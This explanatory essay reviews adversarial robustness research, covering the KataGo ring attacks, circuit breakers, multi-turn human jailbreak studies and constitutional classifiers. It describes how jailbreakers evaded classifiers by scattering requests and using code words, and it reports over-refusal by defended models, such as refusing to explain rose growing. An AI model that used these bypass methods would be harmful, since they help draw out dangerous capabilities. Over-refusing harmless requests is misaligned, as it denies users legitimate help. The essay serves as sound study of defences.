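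Robust networks now lose less accuracy on ordinary photographs. The 2024 network classifies 93.68% of them correctly, about one point below a normally trained network, whereas Madry's fell about eight points short. Designers now use more computing and training data to make classifiers robust.

Part of the remaining 26-point gap also can't be closed. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that their network had misclassified, and people misclassified many of them too. The benchmark lets an attacker change each colour value by up to a fixed amount, whatever the picture shows, which can be enough to make a tiny photograph unrecognisable to anyone. A score of 100% is therefore unrealistic, and some of the slowdown may be due to the test. Bartoldson's team still expected more computing and better synthetic images to bring further gains, up to a limit.

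The pattern of 2022 held, with abilities rising much faster than people expected and robust accuracy rising slowly. This fits the concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that worst-case performance would continue to lag behind average performance. But the two trends come from different kinds of model. Improving a language model's algebra does not make a classifier of small photographs more robust, and the researchers working on such classifiers had far less funding. The benchmarks show that robustness did not keep pace with the rest of the field, but they can't show whether a very capable model would be robust if its developers spent as much on robustness as they do on capability.

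### Carlini's question

Robust accuracy is easy to score, but few people care how a network labels altered thumbnails. Many would like to know whether they can trust a chatbot with their email, and forecasting that requires someone to define in words what would count as success.

In November 2024, Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many of the image defences, published a questionnaire of about 30 questions on the future of AI. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complained that people with confident opinions about AI usually state them too vaguely for anyone to refute. For half of the questions, respondents give the probability that something will happen. For the other half, they give a range that they are 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini promised to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their answers.

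One question is when there will be a state-of-the-art open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, that reliably withstands both jailbreaks and prompt injection. The same question is used in *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. A model qualifies if it has been out for a while, people generally agree that it is hard to break, and no research paper has shown how to break it. It doesn't have to be perfect, only as secure as ordinary modern software such as Linux, Chrome, Word and PDF viewers.

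Researchers find holes in Chrome all the time, and much of its security comes from how quickly Google repairs them on everyone's computer. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. Such a model has to be robust when it's released, or at least robust enough to last "a while" without repairs. If a single paper showing a break disqualifies a model, as the criteria suggest, the standard is stricter than the one Chrome meets.

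Developers of open-weight models also can't rely on the defence that has helped closed models most. The review *AI in 2025* judged that adversarial robustness was "not improving much" and credited the practical gains to auxiliary models, such as the safety classifiers that check a chatbot's requests and answers. A company can make every request pass through a classifier on its own servers, but someone who downloads a model can run it without one. Carlini's question is therefore mostly about the model itself, and the answer could still be no even if a company protected its closed chatbot very well.

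In September 2025 the Manifold market gave these odds that a qualifying model would exist by 1 January of each year:

| Date | Market odds |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% |
| 2027 | 51% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2029 | 76% |
| 2030 | 83% |

These look fairly optimistic, but only seven people had traded, so one of them could have moved any of the figures a long way. The odds also fit together badly. If P is the probability for one January and Q the probability for the next, the chance that a qualifying model arrives during the year between them, given that none has arrived before, is

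$$\frac{Q-P}{1-P}.$$

This comes to 37% for 2026, 12% for 2027, 44% for 2028 and 29% for 2029. There is no obvious reason for the chance to fall so sharply in 2027 and rise again in 2028. The dip probably arose because different people bet on different dates and nobody corrected the result. The market reflects a few guesses and shouldn't be treated as a considered forecast.

The first date has passed, and by the written criteria the answer for it is no. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco in the last weeks before the deadline. It used automated attacks, some a single message and others a whole conversation, and found "pervasive vulnerabilities" in every model. The study covered only eight models, but the criteria also require general agreement that a model is hard to break, and there was no such agreement about any open-weight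 model. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026) described another weakness, which comes from a feature built into open-weight models and which earlier testing had largely neglected.

Traders gave a yes only a 22% chance, so a no doesn't count against them. The 51% for 1 January 2027 is a bolder forecast. A model must have been out for a while to qualify, so a yes on that date would require one that people had attacked for months in 2026 without publishing a way to break it.

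## Superhuman Go programs and the attempt to train the weakness away

Go programs have outplayed the best humans since 2016, so they can be used to check whether exploitable weaknesses go away as AI systems improve. People could reasonably hope for this with image classifiers and chatbots, which still make plenty of mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Go programs also provide an unusually clean test of the common prediction that a known weakness disappears once developers train the system on examples of it. Every game ends in a win or a loss, which leaves little room to argue about the results. Researchers found a weakness in KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, and attacked it again after its developer had trained it on examples of that weakness.

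### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo combines a neural network, which estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, with a search that uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches before it plays.

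Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy and could query KataGo's network about any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing made no difference to the result, and the attacking program lost all of its next 1,000 games.

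Training against the patched program produced a much more serious attack. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, surrounds the ring, and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than any human, this attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker used 600 visits and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people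 have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

### Counting liberties around a ring

In February 2023, KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation for the weakness in a comment on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, the network probably learns to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works when the group has ends, but in a ring the total can keep going round and count the same liberties again.

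Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ring of 24 stones has six liberties and each layer of the network passes the total on by one stone. After 24 layers the total is six, but after 48 it is twelve, because each liberty has been counted twice. If the ring is in a race with an enemy group that has nine liberties, the network will evaluate the losing ring as winning. Wu found that the misjudgement went away when he edited real positions to break the ring and left the rest of the fight alone. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

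Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one natural game in a thousand. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so it had almost no examples from which to learn a better way of counting. If that shortage was the cause, the obvious remedy was to add examples.

### What people expected

The earliest forecast was right. In November 2022, a poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a thread on a Go server's forum, guessed that a simple reconfiguration might stop the passing trick from working.

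Expectations about rings were more mixed. Around December a poster in the same thread asked whether Go weaknesses were like those of image classifiers, where training on one attack leaves a network open to slightly different ones. The poster thought they might not be, because every attack so far had fallen into a neat category, which suggested that "there's actually an end to it". By about February 2023 another poster there expected training to make the ring attack mostly unviable "by the next championship". That July, a reader of FAR AI's post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* called the problem "almost certainly going to be solved, due to new training". When a second reader asked for testable predictions, the first limited the claim to the ring weakness. A third suspected that training would only move the weakness around, "like squeezing a balloon".

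None of these people gave a probability or a calendar date. Wu was more careful than most of them. That winter, in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, whose forum handle is lightvector, called the new training a "very early experiment" to see whether the network would learn. In the February comment he reported that KataGo's judgement of rings was still improving with each new network and that some cases were harder than others. He did not predict when, or whether, the weakness would be gone.

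### KataGo's retraining

In mid-December 2022 Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's practice games to start from positions with a ring already on the board. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Progress was uneven. At one stage the network overcorrected and predicted that many of the rings would die in a set of test positions where they should live.

By May 2023 the retraining had almost completely stopped the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. They noted that the attacker now needed more computing for each gain in win rate, and thought that retraining KataGo much more might eventually make exploiting it take too much computing.

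*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) was a follow-up by many of the same researchers. They tested KataGo's ongoing retraining and two defences of their own, and trained new attackers against each.

A KataGo network from December 2023 had trained on rings for a year, but one attacker still beat it with another variety of ring. A second attacker, which the team started from an early version that had not yet learned about rings, beat KataGo in a new way. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

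Wu added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. By May the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The "gift" attacker, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, now won none of 200. The team then trained another attacker, which made larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training it.

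### Nine rounds, and a different kind of network

The second defence automated this contest. Starting from the 2022 network, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker, which was far more adversarial practice than Wu had used. It quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time with moderate search. But the ninth attacker, trained against the final version, beat it with a ring that had only a very small group inside.

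The team also trained a separate attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions. It too learned to capture rings, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made KataGo harder to exploit when the program had time to search, but it also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The final version lost 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 network.

The third defence tested Wu's explanation. A vision transformer's layers can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the problem if convolutional layers were the cause. Wu had said in February 2023 that he had "genuinely no idea" whether a transformer would help, although he found a convolutional network's failure easier to explain. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on its own games until it could beat professionals. The original attacker, which hadn't been trained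 against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, though the shortage of rings in self-play may still be.

The table gives the main results. "Compute" is the total computation used to train the attacker and any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the total used to train the program it attacked.

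| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
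| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure in the last column, 467%, is high because the transformer had little training and because the figure includes the training its attacker inherited, which was most of the attacker's total. Retraining the attacker took about 410 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), or 73% of what the transformer had used. The large-ring attacker's new training took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's total.

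The small percentages, however, make defence look more wasteful than it was, because KataGo's total includes the compute it needed to learn Go. A fairer comparison uses only the nine rounds, which added about 6,600 GPU-days to the 2022 network's training. The separate attacker needed 1,401, roughly a fifth as much. Nearly all of the 6,600 went on training new attackers to practise against, and learning to beat a known attacker took little compute.

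### Exploit fixes without a class fix

As its supporters expected, training on examples stopped each attack it covered: the original ring attack, its first successors and the gift attack. These were exploit fixes, but the July 2023 forecast was about the ring weakness as a whole, which needed a class fix. Ten months later, KataGo still didn't have one. The forecast had no deadline, so it could still come true.

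A human beginner can defend against these attacks much better than KataGo. Against the large-ring attacker, the ninth attacker and the transformer's attacker, the defender only has to capture the small group inside the ring in time, which Tseng and colleagues describe as trivial for an amateur. Against the separate attacker from the nine-round experiment, the defender only has to avoid filling the last liberty of its own group. People can learn the danger of rings as one idea, but KataGo seems to have learned it separately for different shapes of ring, of which there are a great many.

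The same method has worked on narrower weaknesses. Go programs used to misplay the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern, until developers trained them on hand-built examples. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that the weakness apparently came back in their transformer, which they had trained without those examples. An opening pattern starts from nearly the same stones every time, so a modest collection of positions can cover most of the important variations.

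Later work has not clearly fixed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues mention another team's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which handled ring positions better but was still vulnerable. KataGo released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but their greater strength is poor evidence that they resist ring attacks. The May 2024 network was also the strongest of its type, and it lost to a newly trained attacker.

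### Is Go too narrow to matter?

The reader who expected new training to solve the problem also called the weakness "a curiosity at best" because it came from one type of network. The transformer result mostly resolves that objection. A broader objection is that Go is a board game with little at stake, and that a flaw in how a program counts liberties has no bearing on chatbots or cars.

Tseng and colleagues reply that Go should have been one of the easiest places to achieve robustness. The program is far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The developers had a clear description of the weakness and could generate as many practice games as their computing budget allowed, each with an unambiguous result. Go programs are built to resist an opponent, whereas for an image classifier this is an extra requirement that tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. *AI Safety in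 a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives KataGo's ability to search ahead as another reason to expect Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. If training on examples fails to remove a weakness under these conditions, it will probably be less effective where nobody can define a correct answer.

This is strong evidence against expecting AI systems to become robust as they become more capable. It is weaker evidence about what will happen with other systems. Wu devoted only a fraction of a percent of the practice games to rings because he wanted to preserve KataGo's normal play, and nine rounds is not many. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find attacks more efficiently.

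The self-play that makes Go data easy to generate may also be part of the problem. A program that plays against itself rarely meets positions that neither side would choose to enter, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is why the weakness is so widespread. Language models may not share this cause, because they learn from far more varied material. But image classifiers don't learn by self-play either, and training them against one kind of attack has not reliably protected them from others.

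The attackers could also play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of the program, an advantage that some developers could take away. A company that runs its model only on its own servers could watch for repeated attempts and update the model in response, a defence that Tseng and colleagues suggest trying. Pelrine's wins show a limit to this protection, because Pelrine learned the strategy from an attacker trained against the public version of KataGo and then used it to beat a bot run by strangers.

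## The prediction that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of 2024

In June 2024 David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, predicted that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of the year. Dalrymple was a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds ambitious research. Few predictions about AI failures have both a named author and a deadline.

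John David Pressman, who opened a betting market on the prediction, said a new paper had persuaded Dalrymple to make it publicly. In that paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) presented a defence that did not depend on knowing the attack in advance. They thanked Dalrymple for feedback on the paper.

### How circuit breakers work

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests, but Zou and colleagues argued that this leaves the model able to produce the harmful answer. Adversarial training, which had worked best for images, again protected mainly against the attacks used in training. Against one model trained this way, the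 attack used in its training succeeded 7.8% of the time, and another attack succeeded 68.7% of the time.

Circuit breakers change the representations themselves. Training uses one collection of harmful text and another of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. If h(x) is the original model's representation of text x, and h′(x) is the representation in the model being trained, each step of training lowers

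$$a\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\,h'(x_s))\big)\;+\;b\,\big\lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\big\rVert,$$

where x_s is a harmful text and x_r an ordinary one. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's state on harmful text away from the original, and the second keeps its state on ordinary text where it was. At the start all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the weights a and b are equal. With two numbers in place of thousands, an original state of (3, 4) might become (4, −3), which has a cosine of zero with it. The later layers can't use such a state to continue the harmful answer, so the model refuses, breaks off or produces gibberish.

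Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way took twenty minutes on one graphics chip. Zou and colleagues tested it on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, once with no attack and once with each of nine attacks. They also tested Cygnet, a version of the same model that combined circuit breakers with related methods. Cygnet belonged to Gray Swan AI, where several of the researchers worked.

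| Model | Average success over the ten tests | Most successful attack | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with refusal training | 38.1% | 91.2% | 8.05 |
| With circuit breakers | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.00 |
| Cygnet | 0.8% | 7.9% | 8.21 |

The only attack that ever worked on Cygnet fed numbers directly into the model, which an ordinary user can't do.

Dalrymple had reason to think this defence differed from earlier ones. A developer can't list every attack to block. Zou and colleagues argued that a harmful answer depends on the same internal states whichever attack produced it, so a developer could address the whole class of attacks by listing only the harms. But the list of harms must be complete. When the researchers trained a model only on examples of cybercrime, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time for cybercrime but 80.1% for misinformation.

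Zou and colleagues also argued that a long answer favours the defender, because the attacker has to keep control at every step. Suppose a circuit breaker had a 2% chance of tripping at each token of a 200-token answer. If the chances were independent, the whole answer would get through only 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, of the time. But they probably aren't, since an attack that makes a harmful answer look harmless at one token is likely to do the same at the next. Zou and colleagues also limited their claim to conversations with a single user message.

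### Three experts have to say so

Pressman's market on Manifold, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, had the same deadline as the prediction and used Dalrymple's meaning of "solved", as Pressman understood it. Jailbreaks would count as solved if a company could be reasonably certain of offering a model with dangerous capabilities over the internet without users drawing them out, even if no company was using the solution yet. The market would resolve to yes if three experts of Dalrymple's standing said publicly before the deadline that jailbreaks had been solved in this sense. Pressman named nine people who would qualify, including Pressman and Dalrymple, and would judge whether anyone else did.

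Before the market closed on 1 January, the price stood at 4%, and 95 people had traded.

Charles Foster, who had bet on no, pointed out that Pressman and Dalrymple had both bet on yes. Pressman offered to sell, and promised to write a full blog post defending the decision if a yes depended on Pressman's endorsement. Another person on the list declined to bet, to avoid a conflict of interest. The bets used only play money, so bias from them was probably a minor problem. A bigger problem is that the market measured what experts said rather than whether jailbreaks were solved. Three enthusiasts could have declared them solved in June, before outsiders had tried to break anything. An expert who privately thought they were solved might also have stayed quiet, so 4% slightly underestimates the chance that they were.

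An objective rule could easily have been worse than human judges. If Pressman had required an attack success rate below 1% on the tests in the circuit breakers paper, Cygnet would have met the condition on the day the paper came out, whereas human judges could wait for better attacks. The criteria in *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, the market based on Nicholas Carlini's question, seem fairer than either approach, because a single published break is enough to resolve the market to "no" and anyone can look it up.

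Dalrymple's definition, at least as Pressman paraphrased it, also doesn't settle whether the model itself has to be robust or only the service built around it. Foster asked whether a company could meet the definition by banning everyone who tried to jailbreak its model. Another commenter answered that AI safety researchers usually reject such solutions because they fear that even one successful jailbreak could be catastrophic.

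### Would it last a day or three months?

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the circuit breakers paper and was affiliated with Gray Swan, was also optimistic, but more cautious. Posting as Dan H on the forum LessWrong shortly before the paper appeared, he called robustness "much more tractable" for language models than he had once thought, and described progress on images as "extraordinarily slow". One sensible argument for the distinction is that an image classifier has to label every altered picture correctly, while a chatbot under attack only has to avoid giving a harmful answer, which it can do by giving a useless one.

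Carlini drew the opposite lesson from images. In the talk that Willison quoted, he said that image researchers had failed at a simple objective, and that a chatbot is harder to defend because a user can ask the same forbidden question in "a million and one ways". Rando and colleagues later agreed that the problems had become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Fabien Roger, a safety researcher who had given feedback on the paper, thought the excitement was premature. Roger estimated the chance that someone would find a good text-only jailbreak within three months at 80% for anything the team released for download and 50% for anything it offered over the internet. Roger later specified that both forecasts were about Cygnet.

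The critic's numbers puzzled Hendrycks, one of the defence's inventors, because they were more optimistic about it than he was. He replied that a 20% chance of nobody finding a jailbreak in three months would be "the most amazing advance in robustness ever", and that even lasting more than a day would be "a tremendous advance". His own team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week. He denied claiming that jailbreaks were solved, though he thought finding them had become "genuinely harder".

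In July someone announced that they had jailbroken Cygnet, by one account three hours after its release. A commenter on Pressman's market objected that this person had been given early access weeks before. So Hendrycks's one-day standard was never cleanly tested. Roger's 80% prediction wasn't either, since Gray Swan didn't release Cygnet for download in those months. The event Roger had given a 50% chance did happen. By early August, testers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, had jailbroken Cygnet over the internet.

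Roger also gave a 70% chance that a simpler method, called a probe, would do at least as well as circuit breakers, but this forecast failed too. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states and stops the answer if they look harmful. Zou and colleagues ran the comparison after Roger's criticism. Over five tests on Llama 3, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against a simple probe, 6.8% against a more elaborate one and 3.1% against circuit breakers. The attacks weren't designed to evade the probes, which should have helped the probes. Roger conceded the point and judged the enthusiasm for circuit breakers "somewhat justified".

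### Refusing to explain how to grow roses

A model that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak, so a low attack success rate means little unless the model still answers harmless requests. Zou and colleagues tested for such refusals with 500 ordinary requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. The original Llama 3 model refused 2.2% of them, and the version with circuit breakers refused 6.2%. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6%.

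In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) found that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on a benchmark of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. In one case the model refused to help someone with Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law". Both sets of figures can be right, because most people rarely write anything that resembles a harmful request and would notice little difference. A nurse or a crime novelist might find the model very frustrating.

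In the discussion under *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one reader doubted that refusing suspicious-sounding requests was a flaw. One of the two researchers replied that the easiest way to make a model catch more attacks is to make it refuse more readily, so part of the measured robustness might come from moving the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests. The researcher still called circuit breakers "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

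In September Hendrycks reported that three models based on circuit breakers and related methods remained unbroken in a Gray Swan contest with about 500 registrants. A commenter on Pressman's market responded that Cygnet models also refused to explain how to grow roses. Traders in that market had already agreed that a model must be about as usable as ChatGPT to count.

### Half an hour with a human tester

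The most informative test took place between late July and early August, with Gray Swan's permission. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 through an ordinary chat window. The testers couldn't see inside the models, but they could send as many messages as they liked. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 harmful requests, each spending at most thirty minutes on it. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and a separate AI model both confirmed it.

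| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Cygnet | 0% in the original paper | 70.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, a form of refusal training | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two Cygnet figures directly, because the earlier tests may have used different settings. They ran both kinds of test on the other three defences, where the gap is still between 20 and 65 points. The people could also send several messages, while the automated attacks could send only one, and more than nine in ten of the successful attempts took more than one message. The gap therefore doesn't prove that people are better attackers under equal conditions, but it still matters when deciding whether to release a dangerous model, because real users will also be able to send several messages.

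The automated tests even ranked the defences wrongly: they rated Cygnet safer than the plain circuit breakers model, but people broke Cygnet more often. A successful attack on Cygnet still took 16.5 minutes on average, and one tester compared the work to squeezing lemons until your hands cramp. Several testers found the models annoying even when not attacking them. One wrote that all of them were too safe, and that as a user "I wouldn't want to use any of them".

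These results came less than two months after Dalrymple's prediction and made it unlikely to come true. A commenter on Pressman's market had correctly noted that robustness over several messages still had to be achieved "by the year's end", but was too hopeful in saying that robustness to single messages looked promising. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by trial and error, that succeeded on every HarmBench request it tried against circuit breakers.

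The prediction was wrong by the definition in Pressman's market. At the end of 2024, no company could rely on users failing to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. This was still true a year later, when *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could jailbreak every leading system it tested. In 2026, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* stated that no AI system on the market had "perfectly robust defenses".

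Hendrycks's milder claim has held up better. Davies found that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Robust accuracy on images, which is a different measure, has risen only slowly. Longer jailbreak times fall well short of what Dalrymple predicted, and they don't show that the models themselves became robust, because much of the practical improvement has come from safety classifiers placed around them. In 2024, Zou and colleagues had dismissed such filters as cumbersome and often easy to bypass.

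## Jailbreak defences in 2025 and 2026: one bypass closed, the class still open

Circuit breakers were meant to make a model unable to produce harmful answers. Since then, the most successful defences have added safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The model behind a classifier may still be able to explain how to make a nerve agent, so the defence depends on the classifier detecting the request or the answer in time.

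### What a safety classifier reads

Anthropic has documented its classifiers in the most detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two. The input classifier reads the user's message and can block it before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

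The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain English. In the chemical weapons version, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each topic, and the developers create more by translating these, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then train the classifiers on the examples. If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

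The developers also have to choose the threshold. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are for help with a weapon. With a high threshold, the classifier might stop 80 of the 100 and wrongly refuse 200 harmless requests, while with a lower one it might stop 97 and wrongly refuse 5,000. The lower threshold would refuse about 280 more harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it stops.

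Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" for the requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless. A wide margin helps against jailbreaks because an attack that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may unblock only requests in the margin, which were unlikely to do harm.

Companies can set a wider safety margin for some subjects than for others. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, said he had asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about the fermentation of sake, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. Few customers will leave over this, but Gleave thinks the same approach can't work for cybersecurity, because writing a rootkit (a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer) is not very different from writing an ordinary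 driver, and AI companies earn much of their revenue from coding.

### The first constitutional classifiers and their successor

Sharma and colleagues built two versions of their system. For the first, they invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole category of forbidden help. To earn up to $15,000, participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One person seemed to have done so, but a fault had caused the servers to keep sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

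This version also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical to sell. The second version was usable, and it cut the success rate of a collection of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more than the unguarded model did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. But the 2025 study did not test the second version against human attackers, and automated tests had made circuit breakers look much safer than they were. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, had found one universal jailbreak.

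Attackers had learned to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to answer in code words, which looked innocent because the output classifier checked the answer without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the input classifier with one that checks each answer together with the question.

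Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the final version checks in two stages. A probe that uses almost no compute screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial, it refused only 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe flagged ended in a refusal.

| | 2025, first version | 2025, usable version | 2026 successor |
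|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic refused | about 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | not reported | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Human testing in the study | about 4,720 hours | none | about 1,736 hours |
| Best result by a tester | no full set of ten answers | – | one attack that answered at least six of eight questions |

The successor's main achievement is that testers attacked the same system that ran on real traffic with little compute. It is less certain that the successor is more robust. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At the older rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but less of that drop is due to the new design than it seems, because the older design refused only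 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it.

Bug bounty participants can miss universal jailbreaks that others find. According to a footnote in the same paper, participants found none in an intermediate version that had two stages but no probe, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

Evading the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but only 32% when Cunningham and colleagues disguised the questions and answers with one jailbreak, and 49% with another. Gleave warns against relying on this effect because newer Anthropic research found that the loss almost disappears in recent models.

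### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

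After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the material in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence that the technique itself was minor, because researchers can show that a safeguard fails without finding out how much else they could extract. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, but it had a strong financial interest in getting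 the model back on sale.

The government could also reasonably worry that other bypasses might exist, even if this one did no harm. Anthropic had doubled its research and engineering staff on the problem to build the safeguards, and outsiders had a way past them three days after the release.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour Amazon had described, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too limited to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

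Anthropic acknowledged that the repair's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how much more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so programmers whose harmless requests are blocked still get an answer, but from a weaker model.

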